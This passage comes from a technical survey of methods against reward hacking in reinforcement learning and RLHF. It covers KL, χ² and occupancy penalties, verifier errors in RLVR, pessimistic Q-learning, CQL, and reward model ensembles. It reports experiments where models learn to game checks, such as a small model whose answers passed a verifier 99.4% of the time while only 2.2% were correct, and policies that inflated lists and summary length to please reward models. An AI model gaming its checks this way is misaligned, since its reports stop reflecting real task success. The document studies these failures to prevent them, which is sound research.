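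In practice nobody can calculate the occupancy measure exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the situations that the current policy reaches from those that the base policy reaches, and use its output to estimate the penalty. They tested the method in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method (higher is better):

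| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose (thousands) | Chat | Tomato-watering game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

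The KL penalty prevented the worst hacking in every setting, but it did not meaningfully improve on the base policy in the glucose and pandemic settings. The χ² penalty achieved most of the possible improvement in the glucose setting but only a little in the pandemic one. All the penalties probably look better here than they would in use, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength by looking at the true reward, which developers normally cannot do. However, the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths.

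The theorem rules out losses but does not guarantee gains. In some environments, the bracketed expression never rises above zero even though both rewards could improve. The penalty also excludes any state that the base policy never visits, even if reaching it would be an improvement.

In ordinary chat training, a penalty on actions and a penalty on occupancy are the same if the whole response counts as one action. For KL divergence, they are also the same when each token counts as an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The only remaining choice is between χ² and KL, and the difference in the chat column is smaller than the variation between the KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the distinction between action and occupancy penalties to matter once developers trained models on conversations of several turns or on tasks with tools.

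### Errors that the reference policy already makes

An automatic check may accept wrong answers from the start. For example, a program can pass the available tests and still fail on other inputs. If the reference policy already writes such programs, the KL penalty preserves the hack by keeping the trained policy close to the reference.

Suppose that on some prompt the reference policy gives a correct answer 20% of the time, a wrong answer that the check accepts 10% of the time, and an answer that the check rejects otherwise. The check gives 1 point for each accepted answer. The ideal policies under a KL penalty are:

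| | Correct | Accepted errors | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| β = 1 | 36% | 18% | 46% |
| β = 0.5 | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| β = 0.25 | 64% | 32% | 4% |

Correct answers remain twice as common as accepted errors at every β, because both earn the same reward. A stronger penalty therefore reduces correct answers and accepted errors in the same proportion.

Real training can do worse than preserve the ratio. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze training with verifiable rewards when the check accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let G stand for correct answers, H for accepted errors and N for rejected answers. For each group, s is the direction in which a small change to the model raises the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. If the model follows the exact gradient of the reward, the share q of accepted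 answers that are wrong grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The first term measures whether changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct answers. They can if the errors resemble the correct answers. This term can be negative. The second term is never negative, and it arises because errors contribute to training in proportion to how often the policy makes them. Other things being equal, a larger share of errors therefore promotes its own growth. If the first term is −0.2 and |s_H − s_G|² is 1, the share of errors grows once it exceeds 20%. In the simplest case, with one answer of each kind and a separate parameter for each, the share grows whenever the accepted error is more likely than the correct answer.

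Accuracy can rise at first even as the share of errors among accepted answers grows. Suppose acceptance rises from 40% to 80% while the share of errors among accepted answers rises from 25% to 50%. Correct answers go from 30% to 40% of the total. If acceptance then rises to 90% and the share of errors to 70%, correct answers fall to 27%, even though the reward is at its highest. In a small simulated task, Moya and colleagues found that the outcome depended on the initial share of errors. At 10%, accuracy improved throughout. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

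They also tested a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2, on a task that required replacing the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that passed the check and 40% answers that failed it, then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds. On new prompts, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The hack was deliberately easy and the small model had already learned it before GRPO, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but not how often it occurs.

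### Why no penalty can tell the errors apart

Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based only on the check's labels can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also losing correct answers. Suppose the check accepts two kinds of answer, A and B. In one world A is correct and B is an error, and in another the reverse is true. The check returns the same labels in both worlds, so the policy writes the same answers and receives the same rewards and updates. Any correction calculated from this record is therefore also the same. If it makes B rarer, it removes errors in the first world but correct answers in the second.

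For the same reason, nobody can tell from the training record alone whether the policy is making any errors that the check accepts. Collecting more labels from the same check does not help. The proof also applies to gradient regularization, because that method depends only on the policy and the check's rewards.

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, but not in which direction. If training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient, the KL divergence cannot exceed (1 − p)/β, where p is the initial acceptance rate. The probability of accepted errors can then change by at most the square root of half the divergence. With an initial acceptance rate of 20%, this limits the rise in errors to 20 percentage points at β = 10. At β = 0.4 the limit is 100 points, so it rules nothing out at that value or at smaller ones, such as the 0.001 used for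 DeepSeek-R1. If training has made the policy more accurate than the reference policy, the penalty can also pull it back toward the reference's errors.

The impossibility proof applies to guarantees that must hold no matter which accepted answers are correct. Developers often know more than the check measures, such as that correct programs never contain a table of the test answers, and this knowledge can rule out many of the cases the proof has to cover. A penalty may also work well on a particular task, as gradient regularization did in experiments by Ackermann and colleagues. A general guarantee requires additional information about correctness, such as audits of some accepted answers.

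### How much safety rests on staying close

Some people hope that staying close to a known good model also protects against more dangerous behavior. The LessWrong forum question *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* cites a thought experiment about a device that grants wishes by any available means. Someone asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, and it blows up the building, which throws her out. The question suggests that such failures were common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s but are uncommon in language models.

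One possible reason is the history of the training algorithms. Trust region policy optimization (2015) and proximal policy optimization (2017) both limit how much a single update can change a policy's action probabilities, and GRPO added a penalty for distance from a reference model. If the model has learned that carrying someone out through the front door is good, it should be unlikely to try an explosion unless similar actions have succeeded before. The writer acknowledges that these methods only make surprising solutions less likely, and that developers would rather limit changes in outcomes than in actions.

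A commenter on the post argues that the penalty may prevent gibberish but not a harmful long-term plan, because the model could write long, natural-sounding paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking. The results on correlated proxies support this objection, since small changes in action probabilities can produce very different outcomes. Training with verifiable rewards often leaves most next-token probabilities nearly unchanged but alters a few that matter a great deal, so a low average divergence per token is weak evidence that a model's plans have not changed.

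The limits on single updates also differ from a penalty for distance from a fixed model, because small changes can compound. If each update can make a response at most 20% more likely, 50 updates can make it about 9,100 times as likely. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, newer methods limit drift from the policy that generated the training responses, not from a reference model.

A policy trained without a reference model can still stay close to the original model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found that reinforcement learning tended to reach solutions to a new task with a low divergence from the original model, and that it preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than fine-tuning on examples did. The policy learns from its own responses, so it mostly reinforces what it already does. This helps limit forgetting, but it does not protect against accepted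 errors that the original model already makes.

*Quantilization* is a stricter way to keep a model close to a trusted one. It chooses at random from, say, the best-scoring 10% of the trusted model's actions, so no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted model. A disaster that had a one-in-a-billion chance would then have at most a one-in-100-million chance. A KL penalty has a similar purpose but doesn't limit how much more likely any one action can become. In the heavy-tailed example, one kind of response became ten million times more likely with almost no penalty.

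Both methods also need a trustworthy model. A pretrained model only imitates people, and *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* identifies a weakness in using an imitator as the reference. In unfamiliar situations, a cautious imitator gives some probability to actions that the person would never take, because it cannot rule them out. If it gives such an action a probability of one in a million, a policy that always takes the action has a divergence of log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty is only 1.4 points. The paper proposes an imitator that asks the person for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading probability over actions that the person might reject.

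## Deliberately low value estimates against overestimation and distribution shift

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, then choose the action with the highest estimate. This favors actions whose estimates are too high. Pessimism counters the error by lowering the estimates, while a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves. Researchers developed most of these methods on video games and simulated robots.

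### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose an agent can choose among ten actions that are all worth 0, and its estimate of each has independent bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, because the action with the highest estimate is the one with the highest error. This overestimation, called *maximization bias*, grows with the number of actions, from an average of 0.56 with two actions to 2.51 with 100.

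The highest estimate can be too high even when the errors are not random or independent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) consider m equally good actions whose errors add up to zero and have an average square of C. They prove that the highest estimate is then too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), which is about 0.33 for ten actions and C = 1.

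In *Q-learning*, the bias also spreads. The algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves this estimate toward a target:

r + γ × (highest estimate in the next state),

where r is the reward just received and γ, the discount factor, gives later rewards less weight. The target includes a highest estimate, so each state inherits the bias of the states that follow it.

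Suppose every state has ten actions with a true value of 0, each estimate equals its target plus fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1, and γ is 0.9. The highest estimate in the final state averages 1.54. One step earlier it averages 1.54 + 0.9 × 1.54 = 2.92, and two steps earlier 4.17. Many steps before the end, it approaches 15.4.

Overestimation can change the ranking of actions because it is larger where there are more actions or noisier estimates. A uniform excess would be harmless. Suppose one door gives a sure reward of 1 and another leads to a room with ten actions, all worth 0. If the estimates for those ten actions have independent standard normal errors, the highest estimate averages 1.54. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second door's estimate averages 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39, so the agent will usually choose it.

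Van Hasselt and colleagues looked for this bias in DQN, a neural network that had learned to play Atari games from the screen image. In the six games they show, DQN's estimates ended well above the rewards its final policies earned. In two games with extreme overestimation, scores fell when the overestimation began.

### Double Q-learning and the smaller of two estimates

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, learns two sets of estimates from separate experience. One set selects the action and the other supplies its value:

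r + γ × Q₂(next state, the action with the highest Q₁).

In the ten-action example, Q₂'s error is independent of which action Q₁ selects, so the estimate averages 0. Using Q₂ this way removes the cause of the bias, so it is closer to a repair than to an offset. When actions differ in value, Q₁ sometimes selects a worse action because of noise. Q₂ estimates that action's value without bias, so the average estimate is somewhat below the value of the best action.

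For large networks, van Hasselt and colleagues introduced Double DQN, which avoided training a second network by using an older copy of the first that DQN already kept for other reasons. Double DQN produced much more accurate estimates and higher scores on several games. But a network and its recent copy make similar errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as only partial.

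The copy helps even less in actor-critic methods, where one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) describes a feedback loop in which the critic overrates a poor action, the actor moves toward it, and the critic's next targets include the inflated value. The actor changes slowly, so the critic and its older copy are nearly identical. Training two separate critics worked better but left some bias, because both learned from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates.

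Fujimoto and colleagues therefore added an opposing bias. Their algorithm, TD3, uses the smaller of the two critics' estimates:

r + γ × min(Q₁, Q₂).

The average of the smaller estimate depends on how the agent chose the action. In the ten-action example with two independent estimates, it is −0.56 if the choice did not depend on either critic, and −0.05 if the agent chose the action that the first critic rated highest. In that case, the first critic's estimate averages 1.54 and the second's averages 0, so their sum averages 1.54. The larger of the two is the highest of eleven draws, which averages 1.59, leaving −0.05 for the smaller. If both critics make identical errors, taking the smaller estimate does not reduce the overestimation, which still averages 1.54.

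Fujimoto and colleagues accept some underestimation because the actor avoids underrated actions, so underestimates spread less than overestimates. The offset also grows with the noise, as the statistical shrinkage of James and Stein does. Doubling the noise changes the offset from −0.56 to −1.13. The agent therefore prefers states whose values it can estimate well.

Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, express pessimism with an adjustable coefficient, β. They average the two estimates and subtract β times half the difference between them. For estimates of 5 and 3, this gives 4 − β. Setting β to 1 always gives the smaller estimate, as in TD3.

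TD3 beat the leading algorithms of its time on seven simulated control tasks, although it also included other changes that reduced noise. Researchers later treated its underestimation as a problem, and *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) builds on TD3 to correct it.

### Conservative Q-learning on a fixed dataset

An agent that can try actions as it learns will often discover that it has overestimated an action by taking it. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent has only a fixed dataset, such as medical records or recordings of human drivers. The policy drifts toward actions that are rare in the data, which is a form of distribution shift. The value estimates for these actions are little more than guesses, and the agent gets no new experience to correct them.

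Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an offset for this problem, known as CQL. For each state, training minimizes

α × [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q of the actions in the data] + ½ × average of (Q − target)²,

where the sum runs over all possible actions, the last average covers the actions in the data, and α sets the strength of the offset. The logarithm acts as a soft maximum. Lowering it pushes high estimates down, while the term after it pushes up the estimates of actions in the data.

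Suppose a state has two actions, A and B, which make up 90% and 10% of the data and have current estimates of 1 and 3. The soft maximum pushes each estimate down in proportion to exp(Q), which gives weights of 12% for A and 88% for B. Subtracting each action's share of the data leaves a net downward push of 0.78α on B and an equal upward push on A. The squared error pulls both estimates back toward their targets, but only weakly for B because B is rare in the data.

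For their proofs, Kumar and colleagues replace the soft maximum with the average estimate under the current policy. With exact targets, each update then gives

Q(s, a) = target − α × (policy's probability of a ÷ share of a in the data − 1).

If the policy chooses A and B equally often, B's estimate falls by α × (0.5/0.1 − 1) = 4α and A's rises by 0.44α. The policy's average estimate falls by 1.78α. The estimate for a single action can therefore be too high, but the estimated value of the policy as a whole is a lower bound on its true value.

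The reduction of 1.78 is the χ² divergence between the policy and the data, the measure that Laidlaw and colleagues applied to visited states. Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL amounts to maximizing reward minus a penalty on this divergence, in a model built from the dataset. CQL therefore works much like a KL penalty whose reference policy is the one that collected the data.

With finite data, the lower bound holds with high probability if α is large enough. The α that guarantees this is proportional to the sampling error, so a hundred times more data cuts it to a tenth. It is also inversely proportional to the divergence between the policy and the data, so it must be large when the two are close. The proof assumes that the algorithm stores every value exactly, though Kumar and colleagues also prove versions for some kinds of network. The bound also requires the policy to change slowly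 during training.

They tested CQL on D4RL, a set of offline datasets from simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to random behavior and 100 to an expert. "Medium" data came from a partly trained policy:

| Robot and data | CQL | Best other reinforcement learning method | Imitating the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 44.4 | 45.5 | 36.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 79.2 | 81.3 | 6.6 |
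| Hopper, medium and expert | 111.0 | 4.0 | 111.9 |
| HalfCheetah, random and expert | 92.5 | 53.0 | 1.3 |
| Walker2d, random and expert | 91.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

CQL helped most when the data mixed good and bad behavior, and did about as well as earlier methods when the data came from a single policy. CQL's value estimates were below the actual returns on all three tasks Kumar and colleagues checked. Methods that take the smallest estimate from a group of critics, as TD3 does with two, still tended to overestimate.

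### Pessimistic value iteration

CQL's offset depends on an action's share of the data, not on how many observations there are. If an action makes up 10% of the data, CQL with a given α lowers its value estimate by the same amount whether that 10% is ten observations or 10,000. *Pessimistic value iteration* instead subtracts a confidence width that shrinks as data accumulate.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, action A has averaged 0.60 over 10,000 trials, and action B has averaged 0.75 over four. Choosing the higher average would favor B, but its lead may be due to luck. With at least 95% probability, both true averages lie within 1.5/√n of the observed averages, where n is the number of trials for each action. Subtracting this margin gives 0.60 − 0.015 = 0.585 for A and 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 for B, so the algorithm chooses A. If B had averaged 0.75 over 400 trials, its lower estimate would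 be 0.675, and the algorithm would choose B.

In a task with several steps, the algorithm works backward from the last one. At each step, it estimates each action's immediate reward plus the value of the next state, then subtracts the width Γ(s, a). It selects the action with the highest result and uses that result as the state's value when it computes the previous step.

The guarantee requires valid widths. In the definition that *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives, widths are valid at level ξ if, with a probability of at least 1 − ξ, they cover the estimation error for every state, action and step at once. The analysis by Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, then implies, with the same probability,

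value of the best policy − value of the learned policy ≤ 2 × expected sum of Γ along the best policy's path.

To derive this, Jin and colleagues define the error at each state and action as the correct target minus the estimate. The learned policy's shortfall is then at most the total error along the best policy's path minus the total error along its own. Subtracting a valid width Γ makes every error lie between 0 and 2Γ. Errors along the learned policy's path can therefore only reduce the bound, so lucky results for rarely tried actions no longer increase it. Errors along the best policy's path add at most 2Γ per step.

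In the example with two actions, if A is better, the algorithm loses at most 2 × 0.015 = 0.03. If B is better but the data contain only four trials of it, the bound is 1.5, which is uninformative because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The same derivation works with any other policy in place of the best one, so the learned policy is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data don't cover bad policies at all.

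Jin and colleagues assume that the data come from the same environment the policy will act in. The data collector may choose actions in any way, even by adapting to earlier results. The guarantee therefore covers a mismatch between the policy and the data, but not an environment that changes later. When rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, they give an explicit formula for the width. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case, since the remaining gap depends only on the number of features and steps.

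For a task with H steps, a simple worst-case width is roughly H/√n. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls this overly pessimistic and recommends a width based on how much outcomes vary. With H = 100, n = 10,000 and outcomes with a standard deviation of 5, the simple width is about 1 and the variance-based width is about 0.05.

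This offset has the best justification of those described so far, because its size follows the likely error and its guarantee specifies which data it needs. However, finding a valid width for a large neural network is difficult. In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) warns that applying the linear theory to arbitrary network features can produce misleading confidence. He recommends measuring coverage first and not deploying a new policy if coverage is poor. Developers who subtract a width from a reward model's scores face the same difficulty.

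### Costs of too much pessimism

Pessimism can keep a policy too close to poor data. In the version of CQL that Kumar and colleagues analyze, if a policy always takes the same action in a given state, CQL lowers the policy's estimated value there by α × (1/p − 1), where p is the action's share of the data. The reduction is α if the action makes up half the data, 9α at 10% and 99α at 1%. If most of the data come from random behavior, the best actions are rare and CQL penalizes them heavily. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL's scores on two simulated robots fell as the share of random data rose, though having fewer expert examples may also have contributed.

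The right strength is also hard to choose. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained agents inside learned models of each environment. In one set of experiments, they subtracted λ times the models' disagreement from every imagined reward. The average scores were:

| | No penalty | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
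|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze navigation (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The averages hide large differences. A penalty raised the score on one Hopper dataset from 54.2 to 105.8 and on another from 24.5 to 48.2, but each needed a different λ. The comparison also favors using no penalty, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings without one. They tuned by testing policies in the real environment, which is common in this field but impossible for a developer with only a fixed dataset.

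Pessimism can also slow learning once new data arrive. Suppose a good action is worth 10, but offline training has lowered its estimate to 2. When the agent starts acting, it tries a mediocre action and receives 5. That action now looks better, so the agent switches to it and performs worse before recovering. Cal-QL, a 2023 variant of CQL, stops pushing an estimate down once it reaches the value of a reference policy, such as the one that collected the data. If that value is 6, the good action's estimate stays at 6 or above, so the agent does not abandon it after receiving 5 from the mediocre one.

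A floor does not by itself make the agent explore. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons why further training often disappoints: the change in data makes learning unstable, and the policy inherits a tendency to avoid exploring.

### Learning without an explicit penalty

Ni and colleagues propose treating unfamiliar actions as uncertain instead of bad. Their example is a choice between two slot machines over 100 turns. The first pays out half the time, and the dataset contains no plays of the second. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent always plays the first machine. A Bayesian agent considers many possible payout rates for the second, tries it briefly and keeps whichever seems better. If the second machine is worse, the agent loses a little by trying it. But if every payout rate is equally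 likely, an agent that always knew the better machine would win 62.5% of the time instead of 50%, so the possible gain is much larger than that loss.

Their algorithm, NEUBAY, applies this idea to larger tasks. It trains 100 models of the environment on the dataset, and their predictions differ where data are scarce. Each simulated run uses a single model, whose identity is hidden from the agent. To maximize its average reward across the models, the agent must use what has happened so far in the run to infer what kind of environment it is in.

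Removing the penalty brings overestimation back, and NEUBAY counters it with long imagined runs. After H imagined steps, the target is the discounted sum of the H rewards plus γ^H times the estimated value of the last state. Only the last term contains a value estimate. With γ = 0.99 and an estimate that is 10 points too high, the target is 9.5 points too high after five steps but only 0.8 after 256.

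Small errors in the model accumulate over long runs. NEUBAY stops a run when the models' predictions disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. It also normalizes each model's internal values, which limits how far one predicted step can move. Most runs were still far longer than is usual in such methods, often between 64 and 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the dataset, runs became shorter, overestimation returned, and the average D4RL score in the table above fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

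The method therefore still limits how far training relies on the models, even though it does not lower any reward. Ni and colleagues define explicit conservatism as deliberate pessimism in learning from a fixed dataset, and this excludes general remedies for overestimation. They compared NEUBAY with leading conservative methods on 33 datasets:

| | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|
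| D4RL walking and running | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit robot hand | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze navigation | 28.8 | 64.9 |

For Adroit and AntMaze, the comparison covers only methods that also learn a model of the environment. CQL scored 61.6 on the D4RL tasks in the first row, so conservative methods have also improved since 2020. NEUBAY set records on seven datasets, but only three of those gains were statistically significant.

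NEUBAY's results depended strongly on the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. Adding a penalty did not help on every narrow dataset, and it made the results much worse on AntMaze, so poor models of the environment probably explain part of the weaker performance on narrow data.

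### Fixed policies and policies that keep learning

The best amount of pessimism may also depend on what happens after training. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that conservatism suits a policy that will stay fixed once deployed, because such a policy cannot correct its mistakes. If a policy will continue to learn, or can adapt by remembering what has happened, ruling out uncertain actions has a drawback. Later training may almost never try a good action whose probability is already close to zero. They cite evidence that reinforcement learning on language models often reweights behavior the model already has instead of discovering new behavior.

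They accept the objection that adaptation should be left to later training when new experience is plentiful, but argue that a narrow starting policy wastes experience that is scarce or expensive. They concede that overestimation returns when conservatism is relaxed, and that some conservatism may still be necessary. Most tests of their position so far use simple choice problems such as the slot machines, or modified versions of existing tasks, because standard benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves after deployment.

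Experiments in *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off* suggest that a change in the task may matter more than whether the policy keeps learning. The experiments compared policies trained on the same data with different degrees of pessimism, then continued training them online. The most pessimistic policy earned the most reward when the task stayed the same, but the most optimistic one did when the rewards and the environment's behavior changed. The same reversal appeared in four controlled settings. The paper therefore proposes keeping a pool of policies and learning which one to use in each state. This method had the best average performance of those compared, on both familiar and new tasks, but it requires training and storing several policies instead of one.

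## Pessimism about the learned reward

A reward model's scores for unfamiliar responses are partly guesswork, and training moves the policy toward responses whose scores are too high. Developers can counter this by lowering a response's score when the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. Pessimistic value iteration requires valid confidence widths, which developers don't have, so researchers have tried several substitutes.

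### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately on the same task. Its members should agree on familiar responses and may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the members' scores:

- the mean
- the minimum, which is the lowest score that any member gives
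- the mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose four reward models score two responses:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.94 |
| Response B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

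B scores higher by the mean, but A scores higher by the minimum and with the variance penalty. Pessimism helps if B is a hack that only Model 4 scores correctly. If Model 4 is wrong, pessimism leads to choosing the worse response.

The comparison makes sense only if the models share a zero point. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only differences between scores matter, so any constant can be added to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt without changing its predictions. If both of Model 4's scores were 3 points higher, the minimum would be 2 for A and 3 for B, and the choice would flip. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this with an extra training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

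Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models, using a separate 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. They saw no over-optimization when they used the ensemble's minimum score or penalized variance, but they did when they used the mean score with noisy labels.

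In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimization required β = 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold score.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The right λ depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a default value from the KL penalty. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight toward the lower scores but pays β for each nat of divergence from the original distribution. The resulting score is

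−β × log(average of exp(−score/β)).

This approaches the mean when β is large and the minimum when β is close to zero. If the possible scores follow a bell curve, it equals the mean minus variance/(2β), so λ should be 1/(2β).

The variance penalty, which assumes a bell curve, can be far too pessimistic when there are few models. At β = 1, the exact formula gives response B a score of 1.33, close to the variance penalty's 1.5 in the table. At β = 0.25, the exact formula gives 0.35 but the variance penalty gives −3, although no model scored B below 0. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as a default for small ensembles, because these contain too little information to estimate the shape of the distribution. With five models, even the estimate of the variance has a typical error of about 71%.

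Their default also conflicts with earlier practice. At β = 0.01 it would set λ to 50, but 0.5 worked best in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n tests. Hahami and colleagues accept that λ and β need not be linked, and that the penalty helps only if the spread of scores reflects the reward model's real uncertainty.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human comparisons instead of labels from a gold model. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task. These models were almost equally accurate on familiar responses. But when one picked the best of many responses, the others often scored its choice lower than it did, especially if they came from a different pretraining run.

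Ensembles worked better when their reward models came from different pretraining runs. On a summarization task, best-of-n sampling with a single large reward model beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble from five runs raised it to 90%. These ensembles averaged their members' rewards. More pessimistic ways of combining the rewards made little difference, and taking the minimum was generally worse.

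Even the most diverse ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to be helpful, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. Training for factual accuracy instead produced short summaries with fewer numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes.

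Disagreement between ensemble members cannot reveal errors that they all share. Each member's score is the true reward, plus the shared error, plus an error of its own. The shared error shifts every score by the same amount, so it shifts the mean and the minimum equally and leaves the variance unchanged. If all four models overrate a response by 3 points, the ensemble overrates it by 3 points too. Adding members averages out their individual errors but not the shared one.

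Ensemble members are likely to share errors because they learn from the same comparisons. If raters slightly preferred longer summaries, every member may learn that longer is better and apply that rule to lengths outside the training data. A model used for evaluation can make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues found less reward hacking when they judged policies with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons than when they used a language model that had not been trained on them.

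Later work reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output layers performed about as well as three separate models. But the three outputs share almost the whole network, so this design offers little protection against errors that all three have in common.

### Measuring unfamiliarity directly

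A penalty for unfamiliar responses can catch an error that every reward model shares. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical responses. The network's predictions are worse for unusual responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward.

They trained this network only on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), then used it to choose among 512 responses per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The percentages of correct answers were:

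| | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Varied reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On the two less familiar tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked best. The method's gains on those tests may therefore reflect a poor reward model more than a well-aimed correction. Like a KL penalty, the method does not protect against hacks that the policy already writes often, because the network learns to treat them as typical.

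*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a related penalty, based on how far a response's features lie from the average for the policy before reinforcement learning. Differences count for more in directions where that policy's responses vary little. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts rewards for uncertainty in both the reward model and the human preferences.

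### Chi-squared preference optimization

A stronger divergence penalty can provide pessimism without a separate uncertainty estimate for each response. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rearranging the earlier formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty gives

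reward = β × log z + a constant for each prompt,

where z is a response's new probability divided by its reference probability. DPO therefore treats β × log z as the response's score and adjusts the policy until these scores predict the raters' choices.

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) replaces log z with z + log z, which amounts to adding half the χ² divergence to the KL penalty. If a very rare response scores 1 point more than all the others and β = 0.1, its probability can grow about 22,000-fold under the KL penalty but only about ninefold under the combined penalty.

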